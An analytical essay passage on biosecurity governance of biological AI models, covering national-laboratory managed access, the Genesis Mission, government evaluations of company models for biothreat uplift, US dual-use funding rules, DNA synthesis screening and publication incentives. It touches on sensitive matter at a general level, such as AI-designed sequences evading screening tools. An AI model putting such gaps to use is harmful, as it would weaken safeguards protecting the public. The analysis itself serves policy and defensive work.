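The other laboratory built an epidemic model for federal agencies alone. The model is agent-based, meaning it simulates many individual people and the contacts through which they infect each other. It is not a biological AI model in the usual sense, since it models populations rather than proteins or genomes, but the decision about releasing it was much the same. Other groups had published their epidemic models openly. This group thought its own model was riskier because it contained fine detail about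 the geography and population of the United States.

The government sponsor told the group to restrict access to its model, and the group believes the decision would have been much harder without that instruction. When an agency wants a forecast, the group runs the scenario itself and explains the results in a series of briefings. The restriction left the group with fewer chances to publish, since few journals accept results from a model that readers cannot obtain.

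This order to keep the model closed is the best evidence that a sponsor can make a laboratory cautious. The sponsor gave up very little, though, because the government was the model's only customer. A sponsor that wants drug companies to use a protein design model would have a reason to order the opposite. An order to restrict a model is also no substitute for a biosecurity review. The order may be right even if nobody has tested the model, but a laboratory that waits for orders will not have checked the models its sponsor doesn't mention.

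The study can't show how common such caution is. Carter and Butchello based the case studies on six interviews in which people described their own organisations' conduct. They interviewed only people who had set up or considered managed access, so a laboratory that had put a risky model online without considering restrictions would not have been included.

The other organisations in the study also took or planned precautions, which makes it harder to attribute the national laboratory's caution to its security mandate. One small international organisation had made a tool that disguises the sequences of dangerous proteins, to test whether companies that make DNA to order would still catch them. It wanted to verify users' identities and have them sign an agreement, but was still working out the terms. A small foundation that supplied datasets for training biological AI models manually removed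 sequences that matched known pathogens or toxins. It did not formally check its users because it had mostly worked with people it knew. A larger funder and developer of biological models had carried out detailed evaluations in consultation with biosecurity experts, which sounds at least as thorough as the national laboratory's ad hoc process.

These organisations took precautions without being national laboratories. The laboratories differed in having ample resources and, in one case, a sponsor who made the decision.

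### Los Alamos on sharing computational models

Los Alamos has an epidemic model, EpiCast, that is much like the one in the case study and may or may not be the same one. It simulates 324 million people, matched to US census data, as they mix in households, schools and workplaces. Del Valle (2025), one of the laboratory's chief scientists, warned in a set of slides titled *Navigating the Dissemination of Computational Models* that such models can now produce results with real biological implications, such as the conditions under which a disease spreads best.

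Del Valle offered three questions to ask before publishing. Does the research enable capabilities that someone could use for harm, such as making a pathogen more virulent or helping it evade diagnostic tests? Could a non-expert easily exploit it? Could it inform or inspire an attacker, for example by simulating an attack in a way that points to the best time or target? The last question is useful because it covers the text of a paper as well as the model. A group could keep its model weights private and still publish a scenario that works as instructions for an attack.

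She also compared biological modelling with nuclear technology, which is subject to treaties, export controls and international inspections. She described the control of dual-use work on computational models in biology as ad hoc, especially for the sharing of models and code. She found that no one inspects this work and that only journals and funders enforce controls on it. She said existing biosecurity guidelines concentrate on laboratory experiments and neglect generative models and computed results.

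Her comparison weakens the argument from culture. Scientists at a weapons laboratory withhold nuclear secrets partly because written rules identify the secrets and set penalties for revealing them. No similar rules cover most biological AI models, so a scientist who is careful with classified work may treat a protein model as ordinary science. The laboratory with the biodefence tools told Carter and Butchello that strong norms of openness were one obstacle to managed access. A security mission can also be a reason to share. In 2017, Los Alamos presented its disease modelling as a way to make such models more accessible to public health workers.

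### The Genesis Mission

Sponsors can push for speed as well as restriction. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI to accelerate science. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, AI models and federal datasets. Scientists can use the platform to train scientific foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. Biotechnology is one of six priority fields.

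The order requires the Secretary to meet classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards and to apply export controls to outside collaborators. It also requires standard agreements for sharing models and data, and procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. A dangerous biological AI model kept on such a platform would be under something close to managed access.

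However, these provisions mostly protect federal assets from theft and unauthorised use. They don't require anyone to assess whether a model could help a person cause biological harm, or whether a laboratory should publish its weights. The order does not mention biosecurity. It gives the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them, but sets no date for assessing the risks of any model. The Secretary's annual report must cover scientific advances, publications, prototypes and commercialisation, but need not state how many models the laboratories tested for misuse or held back.

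A manager who reads an order launching a programme will learn that the department counts results. That count would fall if a release were delayed, but it would not show whether a review had been skipped. The order doesn't have to contain every safety rule, though, and laboratories may review models under their own procedures.

The Genesis Mission grew quickly in 2026. Its director, Darío Gil, said at an event that scientists had submitted more than 5,000 proposals and the Department of Energy had started 297 projects (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*). He wanted the programme's tools to reach all American scientists and engineers, and collaborators abroad. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the last awards of the programme's first year on 8 October. (A presidential order has required federal agencies to call AI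 "super intelligence" since September 2026.) ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models, and the University of Washington will develop tools for predicting and designing enzymes. The projects' stated purposes are ordinary, such as hardier crops, so a quick first sorting by risk would probably be enough for most such projects.

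A larger project shows how strongly a mission can favour openness. In October 2026 the department, NIH and Biohub, a non-profit research institute, agreed to build an open collection of biological data for models that predict how cells respond to interventions. The department and Biohub are each investing at least $500 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*.

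Open data on cells need not be dangerous. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a proposal earlier in the year to restrict a narrow band of biological data and leave the rest open. They were mainly worried about data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some developers were guessing. If the cell project's collection came to include viral experiments, its partners would also have to judge which data are risky before publication.

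The need for funding adds to the pressure for results. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft bill would provide about $468 million for Genesis work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Gil told FedScoop that he had no bigger priority than Congress. He has also had to answer reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). An official in his position needs discoveries to show to appropriators. Congress could reward careful review in the same way if it asked for the number of models assessed.

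### Company models in government laboratories

National laboratories also test and use models built by companies. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced an evaluation of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, which could take in images and speech as well as text. Buntz (2024) described the plan in *Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI to test genAI-based biological threats*. Earlier evaluations had relied on written questions, but this one would involve real laboratory work. A person could show the model their equipment through a camera and ask what had gone wrong. The researchers would use harmless stand-in tasks and materials.

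The evaluation with OpenAI uses Los Alamos's expertise well, because few AI companies could run such experiments safely by themselves. It has a weakness as an independent check, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for measuring and handling dangerous abilities, was to guide the evaluation. Los Alamos could measure those abilities skillfully and honestly and still have no say over what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

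Laboratories have since become users too. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, in April 2026 and soon began offering it to selected biodefence groups. Lawrence Livermore was one of the first, and OpenAI covers the cost of access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how Livermore combines AI with supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate possible medical countermeasures. R&D World also reported OpenAI deployments at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory.

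There is a good case for these partnerships. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy panel, argues that companies need the government's information about biological threats to build meaningful safeguards, and that agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. A laboratory that refused all such partnerships would stay independent but would know little about the models it was supposed to judge.

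A laboratory that tests one of a company's models while relying on free access to another has something to lose by publishing an unwelcome result. Even without a threat, a manager can work out that the company may be slower to renew access for a harsh critic. Whether that happens depends on the terms, especially who chooses the tests, whether the laboratory may publish without the company's consent, and whether access continues after a bad finding.

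The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models, shows both the benefit and the difficulty of government testing. Rishi Sunak, who created it as prime minister, said that companies cannot be left to "mark their own homework". In April 2026 Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public over fears about its hacking ability, and the institute released its findings six days after the announcement, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts cited the findings widely. No other government body outside the United States had received access for safety testing, and the institute's access depended on Anthropic, which chose who received Mythos. The Star, which carried the same article, noted that former OpenAI and Google employees work at the institute. They know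 how the models work, but some may also have friends at their old companies or hope to return.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies could supply as much as two-thirds of the total. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will collaborate on research.

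Credits from OpenAI are less flexible than cash because the lab cannot spend them on a rival's model or a biologist's salary. The lab will probably design its work around the models it can use for free, and moving to other models later would be expensive. The companies may gain a prominent customer and some goodwill from the government, which also has to decide how to regulate them.

The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but it has not yet given details of the committee. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, Anthropic's head of international affairs, who welcomed the announcement, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This connection is a reason to make the committee's membership and the funding terms public, though it is not evidence of anything improper.

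The lab's job determines how much the company support matters for biosecurity review. The Hindustan Times described one of the lab's two objectives as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government describes the initial work more narrowly, as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. A lab that uses company models to design vaccines needs less independence from the companies than a body that decides whether those models are safe to release. The AI Security Institute has the second kind of job, and the government gave it additional public money in the same announcement. The company support would become a problem if ministers later asked the new lab to assess its suppliers' models because it had gathered the relevant experts.

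Testing GPT-4o or using GPT-Rosalind does not in itself check the biological models that national laboratories build. Los Alamos could apply the same methods, including harmless stand-ins, to its own models before release, and it would already have the staff. But OpenAI wanted its model tested, and testing a laboratory's own model also requires a sponsor or manager who wants it done.

Some users will worry more about a laboratory's ties to the government than about its ties to companies. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees feared that managed access run by a US national laboratory might not work for models meant for users around the world. Another pointed out that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. If such people stay away, even a very secure government platform could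 fail to reach many of its intended legitimate users, who would then have a reason to look for an open model.

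## Research-funding conditions at universities

Universities have no security mission and rarely have a sponsor who orders them to keep a model closed. But most of their biologists depend on grants, and funders can require precautions as a condition of a grant. The applicant and the university agree to the precautions in writing, and the funder stops paying if they break the agreement. This is the clearest case of a penalty tied to review (S in the formula), because a researcher can lose the grant even if no one has been hurt.

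A funding condition also avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the funder withholds money that the group has not yet received. The funder sees the project before it starts, when the training data and release plan can still change. But a condition doesn't affect researchers who don't want the funder's money, and it doesn't address dangers that its terms leave out. American rules have both limits.

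### From the 2012 policy to Executive Order 14292

The US government began attaching conditions to funding for dual-use research after the H5N1 ferret experiments. Scientists working on the virus voluntarily halted their experiments during the controversy, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, while the government wrote rules. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to search the projects they funded for "dual-use research of concern", defined as any of seven kinds of experiment on any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy extended the duty to universities, which had to set up review committees or risk losing funds. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added a separate review of potential pandemic pathogens, which GAO criticised for its vague threshold.

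In May 2024 the White House overhauled its rules for risky pathogen research, partly because of concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). More experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that review committees could expect to evaluate substantially more projects.

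The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was in operation.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, which contains the ban that the NIH director announced later that month. It drops the list of pathogens. Federal agencies may not fund research with any biological agent (a microbe, a toxin or infectious material that can cause harm) if the work could have serious consequences for society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

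- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these outcomes go back to the Fink Report, a 2004 National Academies study. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that make up ordinary life.

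Research that has the potential to lead to one of the outcomes can still receive funding, but only after an outside review confirms that it does not fall under the ban. The government has tried to fix the kind of vagueness that GAO found in the earlier rules. An experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they think it is technically possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates work nobody may fund from work that needs a review.

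Besides universities, the policy covers any company that takes federal life sciences funding, and it counts scientists at contractor-run national laboratories as researchers with the same duties.

### Who evaluates a project

Each proposal passes through several checks:

1. The scientist leading the project decides whether it meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may do so, a university committee of at least five people with life science expertise, and no conflict of interest, weighs the risks and benefits with the scientist. For a project that might get funded, they also write a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category.
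3. A designated university official certifies that every application is accurate.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for projects that scientists should have flagged.
5. A single independent body, serving the whole government, reviews the flagged projects, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

Unlike the review group that GAO examined, the independent body has to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. As written, the process takes place before the work starts, involves people with no stake in the work, can change the project and leaves a record.

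The process is weakest at the start, because a scientist who wants the grant makes the first judgement. A proposal that nobody flags never reaches the independent body unless the agency or an audit catches it. The body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which scientists reported no concern. Suppose a researcher receives $500,000 a year in federal funds, so that a five-year ban would cost $2.5 million. If auditors checked a quarter of the attestations and always spotted a missing review, skipping it would cost the researcher $625,000 on average, about three times the $200,000 that review costs in the invented example. At an audit rate of 8%, the expected loss would equal the cost of review. But there is no minimum audit rate, and since NIH alone funds tens of thousands of grants a year, one body will struggle to audit close to a quarter of them. At 1%, the expected loss falls to $25,000.

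### Lost funding and the False Claims Act

A researcher or university that violates the duties of oversight, tracking or reporting can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole university. Even failing to recognise and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous can bring these penalties.

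The policy also draws on the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a university can't protect itself by avoiding checks. An honest misjudgement is not fraud. If an official certifies that the university has evaluated a project when nobody has, each later request for payment on that grant may be a false claim.

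The government must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could affect the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a rule a condition of payment does not by itself prove materiality. Under the July 2026 policy, recipients will have to confirm in their contracts and grant agreements that compliance is material. A court could still disagree, but the confirmation would make it harder for a university to argue that compliance did not matter to the government.

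Unusually, the False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, generally 15% to 30%. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal grants, and the former employee who brought the case received more than $33 million. If a court treated an entire $2 million grant as the government's loss, a university would owe three times that amount, or $6 million, and the whistle-blower could collect between $900,000 and $1.8 million.

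Most congressional oversight of missing reviews fails because outsiders can't see that a committee never met. A postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory can see this, and the Act's reward gives that person a large financial reason to report it. The reward may raise the chance of detection more than the audits will.

### What has taken effect

Most of this system was not yet operating in mid-November 2026. The policy gave the government until 18 October to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities, although an earlier passage allows agencies 180 days to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees, and agencies should put the new terms into awards by the same date. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and included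 no NIH guidance for it.

So far, only the suspension binds researchers. NIH confirmed in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. The suspension ends once agencies have issued guidance and the review bodies exist, so nobody can know yet whether the new penalties make universities more careful.

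### Why the policy largely omits biological AI models

Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The clause covers both building models and using them to design new biological agents. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a real agent that resulted from this work and would meet one of the two definitions.

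Take a university group that trains a model on viral sequences, uses it to design a variant that might spread more easily, and publishes the weights. None of those steps falls under the ban. If the same group then applies for a grant to make the variant, the whole apparatus of committees, certificates and independent review applies. If somebody else downloads the weights and makes the variant with private money, the group's own funding conditions have no bearing on it. (The policy does tell universities to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which might in principle reach a dangerous set of weights, but there is no procedure for deciding when it does.)

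Research outside the ban can still be covered by the policy. Universities that receive federal life sciences funds must evaluate all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions, and the government's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) tells staff that the policy applies to work done on computers as well as in cells and test tubes. A scientist who builds protein models may well have to sign an attestation. But the question on the form concerns research with a biological agent, and model weights are not a biological agent. The scientist can truthfully report no concern without testing what the model can do, so the attestation does not replace a biosecurity review.

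The exception for entities of concern depends on who takes part in the research, regardless of what the model can do. It covers research in countries the government designates as countries of concern, and work elsewhere abroad by designated institutions or individuals. A joint project to predict crop yields with a laboratory in such a country could lose federal funding, while an American group could build a model of viral transmissibility without breaching the ban. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but this monitoring places no duty on any developer.

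### Arguments for and against the exclusion

A rule covering every biological AI model would waste effort on the many harmless ones and send models to the wrong reviewers. University committees need expertise in the life sciences, and the policy's list of fields for the independent body includes microbiology and law enforcement but not machine learning or computational biology, though the body may add others.

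A design also has to be physically made before it can be a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that someone has to make and test them to find out. If the danger arises only in the laboratory, controls on laboratory work may be enough.

Experience with pathogen research supports a worry about over-compliance. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the dispute over the new US rules, puts the number of projects paused in 2025 at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall suggested that the policy was intended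 to chill all research related to infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Universities have a reason to overreact, because a university loses some time if it flags a harmless project but may lose five years of funding if it misses a dangerous one. Administrators will stop more harmless work as the penalty grows and the standard becomes vaguer. Extending the same rules to software, where reviewers agree even less about what is dangerous, could lead a cautious university to block publication of all virus models, including those that help vaccine designers.

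The main argument against the exclusion is that laboratory controls come too late for a model with open weights, because the person who misuses it need not be a grantee, or even in the United States. The grant application may be the government's last chance to influence the model. It is also odd that the policy treats an "information hazard" as a possible serious consequence of research, and requires scientists to consider informational risks, but leaves out the software that might carry the most dangerous information. In *Nature*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed that dual-use policies should reflect the risks of new technologies such as AI while acknowledging the benefits of modifying viruses, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

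The arguments for the exclusion justify leaving out most models, but not all of them. A funder could require review only for models trained on, or intended to predict, a short list of traits such as transmissibility and immune escape. If that covered one in 50 of the models in Epoch AI's database, the hypothetical cost would fall from about $239 million to $4.8 million. Agreeing on the list is difficult, and Pannu asked Congress to give that job to a federal testing body. Until the list exists, adding models to the July 2026 policy would probably produce more paperwork than testing.

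### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The government has put more effort into the step between a digital design and a living organism. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that do the same. Under a 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that met its screening requirements. Executive Order 14292 called for a revised version, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

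Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the certification requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems by attacking them, which is a stronger check than accepting a supplier's word. Penalties resemble those in the July policy and include up to five years without federal funds and possible liability under the False Claims Act.

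NIH grantees must comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA and RNA and by 11 October 2027 for the machines that synthesize them. The 2024 requirements apply until those dates. These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, who are not necessarily the people who build models.

Screening is the best answer to the complaint that funding rules ignore software, because it can stop a dangerous design whoever produced it, but it works only if the screener recognises the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools could fail to detect new sequences of concern designed with AI. A biological AI model might therefore weaken the check that is supposed to make reviewing the model unnecessary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences and to extend the rules to every supplier, because privately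 funded laboratories can still buy from companies that don't screen.

### Horsepox and privately funded research

The reconstruction of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, illustrates how much the source of research funding matters. In 2017 it emerged that researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada had rebuilt the virus from mail-ordered DNA, which raised the fear that someone could recreate smallpox in the same way. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, had paid for the work, which cost about $100,000 according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser. The team published its method in January 2018.

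The American dual-use rules did not cover the horsepox project because it had no federal funding and because the 15 listed agents included smallpox but not horsepox. The 2026 policy would close the gap in the list, because recreating any extinct agent is one of its seven prohibited outcomes. It would only partly address private funding. A university that receives federal life sciences funds would have to report such a project to its main federal funder every year, even if a company paid for it, but the government only encourages the university to have procedures for stopping it. An institution with no federal funds would face no obligation, only a warning that ignoring the rules might affect its eligibility later. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

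Developers with their own funding built several of the best-known biological AI models, including Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3. Even a funding rule written for AI models might not have covered any of them, unless a university partner's grants brought the project under the rule. Such a rule would have more effect on the many models that university groups train, though a professor could still use a company's gift to pay for a risky one.

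### Funders outside the US government

Charities, foreign research councils and companies could set their own conditions. None is publicly known to have required a biosecurity review of a biological AI model as a grant condition in 2025 or 2026, but grant agreements are often private, so some may have done so without announcing it. The funder in Carter and Butchello's case studies that carried out detailed evaluations also developed models, and reviewing its own model is different from requiring a grantee to review theirs.

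A private funder could require review without the False Claims Act or a government-wide committee. It could withhold the last $250,000 of a $1 million grant until the group delivered a review by people the funder had approved, and forbid publication of the weights until then. The withheld money would exceed the $200,000 cost of review in the invented example. The funder would also be nearly certain to notice a missing review, since it would only have to check whether the document had arrived. It would still need someone able to tell a serious review from a perfunctory one, and it would risk losing good applicants to funders who asked for less.

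## Publication, career rewards and open science

A funder that demands a biosecurity review has to compete with the other things academic scientists want. Chief among these is credit for discoveries, because credit brings grants, promotions and prizes. Critics of careless releases often blame "open science" or "publish or perish", but those phrases run together three pressures:

- Journals and funders have rules about sharing code and data, which apply when an author publishes.
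- Promotion committees reward open tools over the length of a career.
- Scientists hurry because they fear that a rival will publish first.

The race to publish raises C, the cost of review, for every review, because reviewing takes time. Sharing rules and promotion criteria raise C only if the reviewers conclude that the developer should restrict the model.

### Rules on sharing code and data

Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available when they publish, according to Carter and Butchello. Several of their interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what to release in full and what to control more carefully. The national laboratory with the restricted epidemic model had few journals left where it could submit its work.

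Authors can negotiate exceptions to journals' rules on sharing code and data. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal accepts that authors sometimes cannot share code or data openly, and that it considers biosecurity when deciding whether to allow an exception. But each author has to argue the case separately to an editor with no agreed standard for judging it, so a professor who expects a long argument may find it simpler to publish everything.

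Editors could lose little by asking developers to publish a model's code but not its weights. Carter and Butchello suggest that the code alone may be enough to show what the developers have contributed to the field. Referees who want to check the model's predictions also need the weights, but a journal could arrange access for two or three people without publishing the weights.

Scientists' habits can change quickly when leading journals agree on a rule. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, used to delay sharing their data. In 1998 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for these structures, campaigned to change this. The National Institutes of Health, *Nature* and *Science* then began requiring authors to deposit each structure before publishing, and other journals soon followed, as Hill and Stein (2025) recount in *Race to the Bottom*. The same journals could require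 evidence of a biosecurity review, but that rule would be harder to enforce. An editor can quickly confirm that a structure is in the archive, whereas judging a review takes expertise that few editors have.

### What promotion committees count

Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who sits on promotion and tenure committees, thinks Carter and Butchello's framework overlooks the incentives of academics like him. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), he wrote that committees reward publications, open-source code on GitHub and open weights on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It took years to persuade them to count software at all. He believes most still would not treat a managed-access release as a meaningful contribution.

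This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it could hold even if tenure committees don't dislike closed models, as long as they give no credit for them. A young professor who posts a model's weights gains users she can cite when she applies for tenure. If she keeps the weights and vets everyone who asks for access, she has fewer users and more work.

Managing access to a model also takes years of work, because someone has to keep the software running, check users and answer their questions after the grant has ended. Carter and Butchello warn that even a simple registration process is hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. Academic laboratories often have both problems, and the students and postdoctoral researchers who build a model leave after a few years. A small foundation in the case studies also spent a lot on lawyers because its data contributors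 wanted different licence terms.

These costs vary with a model's risk, however. Hugging Face lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model, which would partly provide the check that Carter and Butchello propose for their second-lowest risk level. The expensive checks, such as verifying identities and projects, apply to the two highest levels, where Carter and Butchello expect fewer models to fall. Turner's objection is therefore strongest for a small number of models, but those models matter most for biosecurity.

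Scientists in open biology already accept access controls that protect their credit. The same foundation gave contributors of new datasets an embargo period in which to publish or file for patents, and it ran its managed-access system mainly to enforce that embargo. Users had to request access by email and use an assigned key.

### The race to publish first

The best evidence on racing comes from structural biology. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the Protein Data Bank. Structures are unusually well suited to such a study because the archive scores each one objectively. Its measures include how fine the detail is, how well the model fits data the scientist set aside as a test, and how many of the protein's angles are physically implausible.

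Hill and Stein estimated each protein structure's scientific potential by predicting its citations from facts that a researcher could have known beforehand, such as how many papers already existed about the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race, meaning that a second team had finished the same structure before the first team's came out. Scientists completed the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and these structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

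Hill and Stein found nearly the same quality gap after accounting for protein size, which suggests that the gap does not arise simply because important proteins are harder to solve. It also persisted when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins cannot explain it either.

Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups set up to solve a wide variety of protein structures and make them available. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other scientists, and so had less reason to care about being first. Their structures were about as good as other scientists' for low-potential proteins and clearly better for high-potential ones. Using the consortia as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition led scientists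 to finish high-potential structures over four months faster than low-potential ones and lowered the quality of the high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this conservative, because consortium scientists may care somewhat about priority too.

They also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and performed fewer quality checks. This finding is the most relevant to biosecurity review, although survey answers are weaker evidence than the archive's record of what people did.

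The study doesn't measure biosecurity, and some features of structural biology make competition to publish first more intense than in biological AI. A protein has one structure, so two teams working on it produce nearly the same result, while two models that predict viral evolution can differ enough for both to be worth publishing. A developer can also have a model reviewed for biosecurity risks while referees are reading the paper, but structural biologists can't improve a crystal after measuring it.

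Other differences suggest that racing would harm biosecurity review more than it harmed protein structures. Scientists cut corners on structures even though a poor one reflects on its author. A biosecurity review does nothing for the paper, so a team in a hurry would probably drop it sooner. Biosecurity mistakes are also harder to undo. Later teams usually improved the hurried structures, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, but no later team can undo the release of dangerous weights.

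The consortia are a mixed example of caution. They were more careful, but they also released their structures over a year sooner on average, because they rarely waited to write a paper. If a consortium with the same mission built biological AI models, it might test them thoroughly for accuracy and then put the weights online at once. Removing the race gives people more time, but someone still has to decide to use it for biosecurity.

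Scientists may also overestimate how much a delay would harm them. In an older survey that Hill and Stein cite, about a third of scientists were at least moderately concerned about a rival beating them to their current result. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. About 8% of the structures outside the consortia were in a race. If a review took long enough to lose all of those races, it would cut the average project's chance of publication by roughly 0.2%. That estimate leaves out the greater attention that winners receive and the rivals who gave up before finishing, so the true loss is larger, though probably still smaller than scientists fear.

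### The dispute over AlphaFold 3's code

Companies face these pressures too, at least when they want to publish in a prestigious journal. On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The code for AlphaFold 2 had been open, but for AlphaFold 3 scientists got pseudocode, a description of the algorithm that others would have to turn into working software, and a web server for non-commercial use. The server allowed ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules, although one of the paper's main claims was that AlphaFold 3 could predict how such molecules bind.

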